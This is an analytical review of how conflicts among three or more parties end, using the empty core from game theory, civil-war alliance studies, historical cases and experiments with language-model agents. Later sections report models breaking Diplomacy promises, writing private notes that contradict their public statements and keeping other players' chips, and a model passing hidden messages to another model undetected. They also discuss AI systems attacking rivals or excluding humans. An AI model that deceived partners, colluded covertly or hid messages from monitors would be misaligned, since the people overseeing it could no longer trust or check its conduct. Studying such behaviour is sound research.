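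Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) argue in *It Takes Two* that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and concessions, while weak rebels who can survive in remote areas may fight for a long time. They studied each government and rebel group as a pair and found support for many of their predictions. Rebel strength can therefore explain some of the variation in the length of wars without a third actor.

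In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013) used annual data on self-determination movements and found that the more divided ones were much more likely to end up in civil war. She attributes this to divisions making promises harder to trust and information harder to get, neither of which requires an empty core.

### Changing sides

Armed groups in a civil war change sides in public, so the excluded party's search for a partner can be visible. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, Christia (2012) argues that each group wants to belong to a minimal winning coalition, so that it shares the spoils with as few partners as possible. Groups also fear winning as the weaker partner, because nobody can stop a stronger ally from turning on them afterwards. So when an alliance grows too strong, its weaker members leave and the war continues.

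Christia developed the theory from the wars in Afghanistan in 1992–98 and Bosnia in 1992–95. She then tested it on earlier wars in both countries and on 53 civil wars, each with several parties and at least 1,000 battle deaths. MIT News' *How civil wars evolve* reports that she spent two years on fieldwork and interviewed dozens of political leaders and warlords, including former Taliban leaders. She estimated each side's power from measures such as troop numbers and territory. She also used records on Bosnian municipalities and Afghan commanders to see whether the same pattern held locally.

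| In 53 civil wars with several parties | Result |
|---|---|
| Wars with at least one change of alliance | 45 (85%) |
| Wars with three or more changes | 27 (51%) |
| Average number of changes per year | 0.33 |
| Average share of the original groups that split or had an internal takeover | 46% |
| Wars in which no group did so | 6 (11%) |

Ethnicity and religion change too slowly to explain so many realignments. Christia concludes that leaders choose allies by relative power and then find a shared identity to justify the choice. Christia also predicts more switching when the groups are evenly matched, because a small change in strength then matters more, and reports support for this.

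One alliance change every three years is still slow compared with the laboratory, where Tremewan and Vanberg's pairs lasted about two seconds. Switching sides in a war takes negotiation and may get people killed. The sample leaves out rivalries among several armed groups that never became major wars, so it can't show how often such groups reach a lasting settlement.

In May 1997 Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek leader in the coalition that held northern Afghanistan, formed an alliance with the Taliban that lasted two days. He made a power-sharing deal with them and let them into the city of Mazar-i-Sharif. When he saw that his group would have less power than he had hoped, he joined with two other ethnic groups in the area and drove the Taliban out. An outbid partner in the majority game would do the same, but so would a weak ally who had just discovered that a promise was worthless.

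In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, fear of a stronger partner can keep the peace. In the wars Christia studies, the fighting has already begun, so a group that leaves a winning alliance out of the same fear prolongs the war.

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of the book and a reply. One reviewer, Costantino Pischedda, objected that a smaller coalition takes longer to win and is more likely to lose, which may outweigh each member's larger share of the spoils. He also found it hard to tell from the case studies whether a given alliance was a minimal winning coalition, and he argued that in Bosnia it clearly wasn't. Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994 while the Serbs were stronger than ever, and they made peace under heavy American pressure.

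Christia answered that the balance of power within each region drove Muslim and Croat choices in those years. She agreed that more study is needed of when regional balances outweigh the national one, and that nobody can measure a minimal winning coalition definitively. Both concessions matter because an analyst who can choose the level at which to measure power after seeing who allied with whom can make almost any alliance fit the theory.

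### Ideology and identity

Some alliances never form even though they would make sense on grounds of power. Paul Staniland, another reviewer, pointed out that Ahmad Shah Massoud kept fighting the Taliban when other Afghan commanders defected or fled, and that Yugoslavia's Communists never sided with the fascist Ustashe in the 1940s. The third reviewer, Zachariah Mampilly, added that followers may refuse to switch sides when their leaders do. When the commander known as Karuna broke with Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers in 2004, many fighters from his own region stayed with the Tigers, and the two factions killed each other in large numbers. A leader who changes sides may therefore bring much less strength than the new partner expected.

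Later studies have found that ideology predicts alliances even after accounting for power. Gade, Gabbay and colleagues (2019), in *Networks of Cooperation*, examined the Syrian war from July 2012 to June 2015. They identified 696 joint operations among some 220 groups from more than 9,000 claims of attacks. They scored 44 major groups from 1 to 5 on how far each saw the war as a struggle between Sunnis and Shiites, how closely it followed the puritan Salafi form of Islam, and whether it wanted to change Syria's borders.

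Of these groups, 31 had carried out joint operations with one another. Groups with similar scores cooperated more, and this held in every version of the analysis, including those that controlled for whether the groups operated in the same area. Groups of similar size also tended to cooperate, but that result was less consistent. *Fratricide in Rebel Movements* (Gade, Hafez and Gabbay 2019), a companion study of infighting, found that ideologically distant groups were more likely to fight each other, as were groups of unequal size.

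The pattern extends beyond Syria. *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?* (Balcells, Chen and Pischedda, 2022) examines pairs of rebel groups that fought the same government at the same time between 1946 and 2015. Sharing an ideology made an alliance more likely, and its effect was larger and more reliable than the effect of sharing an ethnicity. Rebels from the same ethnic group tended to form only informal alliances. Balcells and colleagues suggest that such groups distrust each other because the winner of a fight between them could easily take over the loser's supporters.

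Foreign backers might also hold an alliance together by threatening to withdraw their support. Popovic (2017) argues in *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors* that two groups with the same state sponsor are especially likely to become allies, but Gade and colleagues found no such effect in Syria. They suggest that sponsors may care about formal alliances and overlook joint attacks.

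These results weaken the claim that any group will ally with any other, but they don't refute Christia's theory. Under the theory, groups should change sides less often in wars like Syria's, where the government was stronger than any one rebel group. A joint attack is also a much smaller commitment than an agreement on how to divide power.

Ruling out even one alliance can keep the core from being empty. If any two of A, B and C could win, but B and C will never fight on the same side, every winning coalition needs A. A is then a veto player in the game-theory sense, and the core contains the division that gives A everything. If A and C also refuse to cooperate, only A and B can win together, and any division of the whole prize between those two is stable. An ideological refusal to cooperate can therefore end the cycle of offers even though the excluded actor gets nothing.

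The end of the Syrian war shows that a coalition can also outlast fighting among its own members. In late 2024, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham led several older rebel groups in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. Schwab's *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* describes how these groups had cooperated for years while also fighting one another. Personal ties, mediators and joint institutions often kept their clashes from turning into permanent hostility. Over time the smaller groups lost their independence to a common military council, not always willingly. The coalition became more like a single actor, which leaves outsiders less room to bid for its members.

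### Two struggles that ended with one winner

After Lenin died in 1924, seven men shared the leadership of the Soviet Union as members of the politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. Polborn and Polborn summarise what followed as a series of coalitions that all included Stalin.

| Period | Stalin's partners | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1924 | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Trotsky | Trotsky fails to succeed Lenin but remains powerful |
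| 1925–26 | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev | both lose their places in the leadership |
| Up to 1929 | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Trotsky | Trotsky loses power and then has to leave the country |
| 1929–30 | none of the original seven | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | all three lose their politburo seats |

Trotsky stayed out of the second contest. He joined forces with Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926, but by then all three had lost much of their influence. Within little more than a decade of Stalin's victory, the other six were dead, on his orders or by suicide.

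If the partners had reasoned like the actors in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, Zinoviev and Kamenev would have refused to help remove Trotsky, and Bukharin's group would have refused to help remove Zinoviev and Kamenev. They may have been gambling, as allies do in Polborn and Polborn's model, where a fair chance of winning the final fight can justify joining an alliance. They may also have underestimated Stalin. Polborn and Polborn note that few observers in 1924 would have called him the most powerful member of the politburo. His control of party appointments let him turn each victory into more support for the next contest, as wealth adds to strength in a pillage game.

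The sequence fits a struggle in which nobody could enforce a bargain and people probably also misjudged each other. It doesn't show that the core was empty in 1924, because we can't tell from one sequence of events whether some division of offices could have withstood every coalition of the seven.

Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus took power together in Rome in 43 BC as the Second Triumvirate. Antony and Octavian seemed about equally strong, and Lepidus was clearly the weakest. In 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian then defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC.

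We can check this sequence against Polborn and Polborn's model by assigning Antony and Octavian strengths of 4 each and Lepidus a strength of 2, with a decisiveness of 2. If strength never changes, Octavian has an 80 percent chance of beating Lepidus and then an even chance against Antony. That gives him 0.4 of the prize on average, the same as in peace, so he gains nothing by attacking.

In 36 BC Lepidus's soldiers went over to Octavian with little fighting. If a victor absorbs the loser's strength, attacking Lepidus is worth 0.55 to Octavian as long as Antony stays out, but only 0.31 if Antony helps Lepidus. Helping would also have raised Antony's own prospects from 0.31 to 0.55, assuming that he and Lepidus divided Octavian's troops in proportion to their own. The attack made sense only if Antony couldn't or wouldn't respond, and at the time he was far away on a campaign against Parthia.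 The strengths are invented, but the exercise shows that an ally's temporary absence may matter as much as the balance of power.

### Three powers and one country

In the first partition of Poland, in 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria took about 30 percent of the country's territory without fighting one another. Russia and Prussia agreed on terms first and then brought Austria in. With foreign troops in the country, the Polish parliament had to accept the loss. Poland was the excluded actor, which leaves open why no two of the three powers went on to exclude the third.

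The most likely reason is that the losses from a war between great powers would have exceeded the value of the provinces. The Seven Years' War had ended only nine years earlier and had exhausted all three powers. An equal division among three equal actors is safe if any two would lose at least a third of the prize's value by fighting the third, and nobody could expect to beat Austria with smaller losses than that. If so, the core was not empty, even though any two of the powers were stronger than the third.

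It also helped that each power occupied its own share with its own troops, so it didn't have to trust the others to hand over anything later. And because all three gained land, none could use its share to build a decisive lead over both of the others.

The 1772 partition of Poland among Russia, Prussia and Austria lasted about twenty years. In 1793 Russia and Prussia carried out a second partition and left Austria, which was at war with France, with nothing. In January 1795 Russia agreed with Austria on how to divide what remained, and Prussia accepted its share that October, which left no Polish state. The change of partners resembles the cycle in the majority game. The timing supports the explanation based on how much harm a switch would bring to those making it, since Austria was left out when it could do little to object.

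### Telling the causes apart

War among several parties can result from an empty core, from private information or from promises that nobody can enforce, and all three can be present at once. But they have different implications, which a researcher with good enough records could look for.

| What to observe | Empty core | Private information | Unenforceable promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks before a war | the parties agree about who is strong, but each proposal prompts a better offer to some of them | the parties disagree about who would win | a division would suit everyone now, but a later shift in strength would undo it |
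| Why an ally leaves | an outsider offers a larger share | the fighting changes its view of who will win | its partner has become too strong to trust |
| Effect of accurate information about strength | little | a settlement becomes likelier | little |
| Effect of an outside enforcer | helps if everyone signs before any pair does | little | a settlement becomes likelier |
| Effect of two parties merging for good | a settlement becomes possible | the problem remains | the problem remains |

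The studies of war discussed here don't make these comparisons. Gallop's percentages and Cunningham's durations show how wars turned out, but not which offers the parties rejected. Christia's interviews come closer, because a commander can explain why he changed sides, but she attributes most changes to fear of a stronger partner, which is a problem of unenforceable promises. In a count of alliance changes, a group that left out of such fear would look much the same as one that left simply because the other side offered more.

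Steinwand and Metternich (2017), in *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, try to separate one pair of explanations. In their model, a government and three rebel groups choose coalitions. If agreements are binding, the members of a winning coalition share the spoils equally. If not, they expect to fight afterwards, and each member's expected share is proportional to its strength. Binding agreements lead to far fewer possible patterns of alliance, because a strong group has little reason to share equally with a weak one. For example, when the government has 40 percent of the total strength, the rebels have 30, 15 and 15, and allies fight slightly better together than apart, nine patterns are possible without binding agreements and only two with them. In both, the government and the strongest rebel group each fight alone, while the two weaker groups either join forces or also fight alone.

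Steinwand and Metternich compared their predictions with African civil wars from 1989 onwards. They counted rebel groups as a tacit coalition in any month when the groups fought the same government but not each other, and estimated each group's strength from the area where it was active. They report considerable support for their argument that groups which fight especially well together are more likely to stay together. Their method can't detect an empty core. Two groups may fight the same government in the same month without any agreement. The model also checks only whether a single group would want to change its choice, while the core depends on whether several groups would gain by changing theirs together.

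A more direct test would need the terms of the deals armed groups accepted and those they rejected, and what each group believed at the time about its chances. Christia collected some written alliance agreements. Records of rejected offers would be harder to find, because the people who made the offers often had good reason to keep them secret.

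## Experiments with artificial agents

Records of wars rarely include rejected offers. A computer can log every offer that artificial agents make, and an experimenter can rerun the same situation hundreds of times. Most recent experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experimenter gives each model a role and a set of rules, and often lets the models message one another. None of the experiments below set out to test the effects of an empty core, so readers have to work out from each game's rules whether its core was empty.

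### Choosing teammates

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3, all models from 2024. Each agent had a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team's value was the average of its best scores in the three subjects, minus a coordination cost that grew faster than the team's size, and its members shared this value equally. In each round the agents said whether they wanted to change teams, and one of them could.

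Guo and colleagues call a grouping stable if no single agent would rather join another team or work alone. With a plain prompt, 41.8 percent of 400 episodes ended in a stable grouping. The share was 58.4 percent with instructions to reason step by step, and 73.2 percent with instructions to work through each team's skills and costs. With the last prompt, the share fell from 82 percent for four agents to 57 percent for ten.

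The core is a different test. A grouping is in the core if no set of agents could gain by moving together. Guo and colleagues define core stability but don't measure it. By their formula, an agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in a larger team. No team can improve on everyone working alone, so the core is not empty. Everyone working alone is also the only grouping that passes their own test, yet the agents typically finished in about three teams.

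Six agents can form 203 different groupings, so random assignment should produce the stable one about once in 200 tries. But Guo and colleagues report a rate of 28.3 percent, probably because they tested stability by asking the agents what they preferred, without checking the answers against the payoffs. If so, the 73.2 percent measures how often agents said they were content. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports rates of 73.2 and 58.4 percent, but for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents, so at least one description of the tests is probably wrong.

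In one unstable episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team because its stated preferences were inconsistent. Someone who counted only changes of team could mistake this for the cycle of offers in the majority game. The setting also differs greatly from a fight over a prize, because one team's earnings don't reduce another's, the equal split leaves nothing to bargain over, and no team can attack.

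### Majority rule and vetoes

Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) studies games in which two agents can gain at a third's expense. Three copies of GPT-4.1 each represented a group and had instructions to get it the best payoff. One chose a plan from a list of eight, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan on each list beat the fallback for everyone. Ali ran each game twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity.

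The agents passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, all at one group's expense, and only two of 24 under unanimity, both the compromise. The compromise was in the core under unanimity because every group had a veto and no other plan was better than the fallback for all three. The agents still failed to agree on it 22 times out of 24, so a failure to agree is poor evidence that the core is empty.

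Ali traced the problem to the agent that chose the plan. In 60 further games under unanimity, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the proposer saw every group's payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57 to its own group and more than the fallback to the others. Instead, it offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so the proposer's group got 41.

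Only six of the 60 games ended in a deal that helped everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of 60 did. A proposer choosing at random would have offered such a deal about half the time. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and rejected the other 83. The proposers seem to have sought the largest payoff without working out who would accept it.

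These games can't show whether agents would cycle. Each plan was a fixed package and each vote was final, so an excluded group could not offer one of the others a larger share. Even under majority rule, the core would not be empty, because the plan worth 77, 33 and 71 in the list just described would beat every other plan.

### Games with one winner

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) analysed 999 games modelled on the television show *Survivor* and played by 49 language models. Each game has seven players, who talk in private pairs, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose a winner from the last two.

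This game has an empty core if each player's chance of winning counts as its share of the prize. Any four players who vote together can remove the other three, which guarantees that one of the four wins, and no player has a veto. But the four cannot make a binding agreement. The three removed players would also hold a majority of the five votes that decide the winner, so an excluded player loses less power here than a defeated actor would in a war.

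GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Its opponents could have joined forces to eliminate it, but because Murphy hid the models' names, the opponents had to infer its strength from its play. In the final vote, a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get the vote of a model from its own company than that of another model. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. An eliminated player has nothing left to win, so the voters probably favored familiar reasoning or style, but this preference could still affect which coalitions form.

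Explicit labels can also give agents a basis for taking sides. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript from a 12-agent voting game in which the experimenters told a GPT model that it was a Gemma model. The model proposed removing a member of the GPT group to cut that group from three to two.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 social games, two of them built around alliances and eliminations. The models' ranking in those two games closely matched their ranking in games where some players secretly belong to the other side. Their ranking in economic games, such as bargaining over a sum, was different, so a bargaining test may poorly predict how a model fares when its rivals can vote it out.

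Nash, Shapley, Shubik and Mel Hausner designed the four-player game So Long Sucker in 1950 so that a player must eventually betray an ally to win. *So Long Sucker*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 162 games among four language models in January 2026. It counts 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public statements. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. Models could choose whether to write private notes, and one of the four, GPT-OSS 120B, never did, so the count includes no cases from it.

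In the 16 games among four copies of Gemini, the bank disappeared and the copies talked constantly about taking turns. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but that would be expected of identical players whether or not they cooperated, so the evidence of cooperation comes from their messages.

The project's follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports 605 games in which one person faced three models. The person won 88 percent of them. The models aimed 86 percent of their eliminations at one another, compared with 67 percent expected from random targeting. The three models could have united against the likely winner but mostly did not. The project's two accounts give different figures for Gemini's success in the longest games between models, 90 and 70 percent, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

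### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres. As *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains, players negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously. Nothing enforces the promises they make. At the start, six powers acting together could almost certainly defeat the seventh, so no power has a veto and the core is empty.

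In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. To measure reliability, they had four models play France in eight games each and used GPT-4o to judge whether France's next orders kept its promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, with the other two models in between.

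| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to defend | 19–49% |
| To attack together | 60–78% |
| To support another power's units | 66–76% |

Models mostly kept promises to do nothing and broke those that required action. Duffy and colleagues think the models were weighing how much each promise would set them back strategically, but some of the broken promises may reflect incompetence. In their main tests, the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, and models found support orders especially difficult. The promise figures don't distinguish an ally that tried to help and failed from one that never meant to help.

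A model's relations with other powers usually worsened as it gained supply centres. This resembles the balance of power in Wagner's model, where states turn against whichever rival is close to dominance. It may also come from material about Diplomacy in the models' training data, or from the fact that the models took those centres from their neighbours. More aggressive wording in the instructions also cut the share of units that Mistral-Small left standing still from 59 to 24 percent, and raised Devstral-Small's wins from three in ten games to nine in ten.

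Earlier Diplomacy systems needed specialised training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two that Meta AI introduced in 2022: Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, and Diplodocus, which played a version without messages and so had to propose alliances through its moves. The player Zijlstra has avoided copying Diplodocus's full opening as Germany because it commits so heavily to one ally. Leaving oneself exposed to a partner partly substitutes for a binding promise because it shows which alliance a player is counting on.

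Two studies from 2020 had already shown how much enforcement matters to agents that learn by trial and error. In *Negotiating team formation using deep reinforcement learning*, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues trained agents to form teams under binding agreements, and the agents' shares came close to fair divisions as defined by cooperative game theory. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Edward Hughes and colleagues studied contests in which one player's gain is a loss to others. Ordinary learning agents failed to form alliances in these contests until they could sign enforceable contracts. This result fits the models in which distrust between allies protects the third actor.

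### Two agents against three

Adding agents can also make war more frequent, even without alliances. In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), copies of the same model chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. An agent did best by attacking alone and worst by doing nothing while another attacked. The first attack ended the game. War broke out in 65 percent of 80 games with two agents and 81 percent of 80 games with three.

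Part of this increase comes simply from having one more agent that might attack. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games, but 6 of its 20 three-agent games ended in war. For GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini combined, the number of games ending in war rose from 52 of 60 to 59 of 60. If their agents had been as ready to attack as before, adding a third would have raised the number to about 57. The third agent therefore changed Sonnet's behaviour but may hardly have changed that of the other models.

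The experiment provides little evidence about the core, since the agents had no prize to divide and could not join forces. It shows how hard it is to separate strategy from habits learned from text. When Chupilkin told two agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, and agents often justified attacking with the standard textbook argument of reasoning backwards from the last period. A model might produce that argument by working through the payoffs or by recalling it. Familiar games such as Diplomacy have the same problem, and Ali's proposers show that a model can fail at simple strategic arithmetic when it has no familiar answer to recall.

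### An experiment that varies the core

No published experiment with artificial agents appears to vary whether the core is empty while keeping the rest of the game the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that if agents with different owners play a majority game, no division will be safe from renegotiation. It recommends falling back on the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the largest complaint by any coalition. For three equal agents, the nucleolus is an equal split, which any two of them could still overturn. Whether agents would accept that split is an open question.

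Shinoda and Funaki's experiment with students could serve as a starting point. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have 100 points to divide, and any pair can leave out the third. A and B can always secure 90 points together, and A and C can always secure 80. The experimenter changes only what B and C can secure together.

| Points B and C can secure | Prize needed to satisfy every pair | Core |
|---|---|---|
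| 0 | 90 | not empty |
| 20 | 95 | not empty |
| 40 | 105 | empty |
| 60 | 115 | empty |

The amount B and C can secure together rises in equal steps, while the amount A can secure with either partner stays the same. If an empty core matters in itself, three-way agreements should fall most sharply between 20 and 40 points. A steady decline would suggest that the agents are responding only to the better offers B and C can make each other. No change would suggest that they are following a habit, such as splitting everything equally.

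Each version of the experiment should run once with final deals and once with deals that any partner can abandon until a deadline. It should also be presented to agents as a war, as a business negotiation and as a set of meaningless symbols. If agents bargain the same way under all three descriptions, they are less likely to be drawing on memorised stories about war or business. Researchers should record every broken deal, every excluded agent, the time taken to agree, the points lost, and whether an excluded agent failed to make an offer that would have won a partner back.

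With about 100 games per condition, an experiment would detect a fall in three-way agreements from 60 to 40 percent roughly four times in five. Crossing four payoff levels with two rules about deals and three descriptions gives 24 conditions, or 2,400 games, which is also the number of episodes Guo and colleagues ran.

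## What follows for conflict among many AI systems or AI-armed states

No published work appears to apply the empty core to armed conflict among AI systems or among states that use AI as a weapon. Researchers who study such conflicts have mostly used the theory of war between two sides, and those who mention coalitions are usually addressing a different question. Conclusions about an empty core among AI systems are therefore inferences from the general models, and they depend on facts about AI that researchers still dispute.

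### What researchers have argued about AI

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton takes the causes of war from Fearon and, like Powell, gives little weight to indivisible stakes. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could run it and award the territory to the simulated winner instead of fighting. That leaves private information and the inability to commit as the main dangers. With three actors, a perfect simulator is not enough, because A, B and C may all accept its forecast that any two of them would beat the third and still have to settle which two will join forces. Clifton does ask which distributions of power are safest, and doubts that the answer is simply a single dominant actor, even though such an actor would have nobody left to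 fight.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that good values and high intelligence don't guarantee a bargain. Two capable systems may follow different but reasonable rules for dividing gains, or disagree about whether a threat is a bluff. They would also have to bargain over a common rule, because each rule favours one side. These systems have many acceptable agreements but fail to settle on the same one. With an empty core the problem is nearly the opposite, because every agreement can be overturned by some coalition, even if everybody uses the same rule.

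Torges thinks that developers are better placed than their systems to solve the problem, because they know less about who would gain from each arrangement. They could make their systems compatible or build one joint system. Torges's simple model has two developers. A joint system removes bargaining between AI systems only if every developer takes part, and with three developers, two could build it and leave out the third. They would be tempted to do so even if they had no idea how strong their own systems would be, because splitting the prize between two gives each a larger share than splitting it among three.

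Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats AI and humanity as two parties and gives three reasons to expect war between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the parties may disagree about who would win. AI power may grow quickly, which makes promises hard to believe. And the two sides may lack focal points, the obvious shared limits that help enemies restrain a war, because AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. A shortage of focal points could also matter among many parties, because in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, lasting divisions of the prize depend on a shared convention, and actors with little in common may struggle to establish one.

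In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single superintelligence would probably not share them, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. Even with few such allies, humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They acknowledge that humans could also die as bystanders in long wars between AI systems.

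The majority game supports part of this argument. Suppose that eleven equally strong AI systems compete, that one is on humanity's side, and that six chosen at random join forces and share the prize equally. The friendly system has a 55 percent chance of being among the six. Its average share is one eleventh, the same as if one randomly chosen system took everything, but humans end up with nothing 45 percent of the time instead of 91 percent. Humans are better off with this arrangement if they can live well on a modest share. The advantage disappears if coalitions keep changing and humans cannot recover from a single exclusion. If four coalitions form in turn, each drawn at random from all eleven systems, the chance that the friendly system is in all four is 9 percent.

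Other actors also need a reason to want humans as allies. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two actors can defeat the third, so the weakest is as useful an ally as any other. With strengths of 5, 5, 4 and 1, the weakest never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so nobody has a reason to offer it a share of the prize.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, doubts that being useful will protect humans for long. In the model, an AI that does not care about humans leaves them as well off as before only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need. Leverage is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, plus the fraction humans could destroy in a conflict. Suppose humans need 20 percent of resources. If the AI would lose 15 percent of its output without their cooperation and another 10 percent in a conflict,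 their leverage is 25 percent, which can be enough. If automation cuts the AI's dependence on humans to 5 percent, their leverage falls to 15 percent, which is too little.

Mohseni also finds that human groups offering the same input undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A coalition that jointly controls the input can hold out for more. When AI systems compete for human partners, humans get more, but never more than the value of what they contribute. This analysis mostly treats AI as a single party, however, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI system with no need for human workers might still need human help to defeat another AI system. Humans' hope of surviving as coalition partners is strongest in that case, for as long as they are strong enough to affect which system wins.

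### Where coalitions already appear

The closest use of the core is in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023), which studies not war but cooperation among agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another. Each agent may still serve the others' goals, because its own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. In one example with three agents, Nash's bargaining rule gives them payoffs of 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, although the first two could guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

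Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from every agent, even when outsiders make no threats. The proof assumes that a coalition expects outsiders to pursue their own goals efficiently, in whichever way is worst for the coalition. If a coalition instead expects each outsider to act alone, the core can be empty. In Treutlein's example, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 by acting separately, and a compromise among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two share a goal and can get 8 each by pursuing it, which leaves the third with 5. The third agent holds out for the 15 it would get if everyone acted alone, and the others hold out for 8 each, which together is more than any combination of actions can provide.

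The theorem does not apply to a fight for a prize, because the payoffs are not sums of separate contributions. What A achieves by attacking C depends on whether B also attacks C.

Work on risks from interacting AI systems has given coalitions less formal attention. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) sets cooperative game theory aside in a footnote, though it allows that the theory may yet prove useful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the theory only as a way to divide the gains from a joint project. Its discussion of collusion, meaning secret cooperation that harms someone else, is more relevant. It describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26 percent of the time. Two AI systems that could plan an attack in secret would leave their victim no chance to make one of them a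 better offer.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions cooperative game theory in a peaceful setting, where people dissatisfied with a shared AI system pool their resources to build another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that studies of attack and defence usually compare one adversary with another, and calls for analysis of whole societies of actors.

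*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that peace among several advanced AI systems probably requires every system to lack an incentive for confrontation, and leaves coalitions to future work. The majority game shows that this condition is not sufficient, because any two actors in it can gain by attacking together even though none can gain by attacking alone.

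### Whether there is one prize

An empty core matters most if the actors all want the same thing and one actor's gain is another's loss. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a reason to expect this among states. It argues that a superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage by making an adversary's nuclear forces so vulnerable that the adversary could no longer count on retaliating. Lasting dominance would then be a single prize that every major power wanted, or at least wanted to deny the others.

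AI systems might care less about relative position. Suppose a system gets 95 percent of what it wants from a third of all resources and 98 percent from half. Joining an attack on a third party would then gain it only 3 percentage points, so a small risk of damage would deter the system. Mohseni's argument that AI must become almost perfectly aligned depends on the opposite assumption, that AI goals are insatiable and that extra resources keep gaining value for AI relative to humans. Mohseni accepts that this premise could be false. If it is, the models of a contested prize also exaggerate the danger.

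### Whether one actor can beat all the others

If one actor is stronger than the rest combined, the core is not empty, because that actor can keep everything. Computing power is an obvious measure of strength, since it determines how many AI systems an actor can run and how fast it can improve them. But we cannot use estimates of who owns the world's computing power to tell whether any actor is that strong until we decide who counts as a single actor.

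Suppose a bare majority of the world's computing power is enough to win. Four companies in one country own 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, and a rival country controls the other 30 percent. If the first country's government can direct its companies, it has 70 percent and needs no ally. If the companies act independently, the same hardware is split among five actors, none of which has a majority or is indispensable, so the core is empty. A company's AI systems could also become independent actors, which would divide the total further.

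A lead in time may matter more than a lead in hardware. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI system to become powerful attacks the second as soon as it can. The first system wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes 10 days to prepare, the lag is 8 days and the defence takes 4 days, the first system wins because 10 is less than 12.

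The basic model has one attacker and one defender, but an alliance could change the result. If two followers share their work on defence and cut the time it takes from 4 days to 1, they are ready after 9 days and both survive. There are then three powerful systems instead of one, and they face the problem of dividing the prize. The followers may stop cooperating once the danger that united them has passed.

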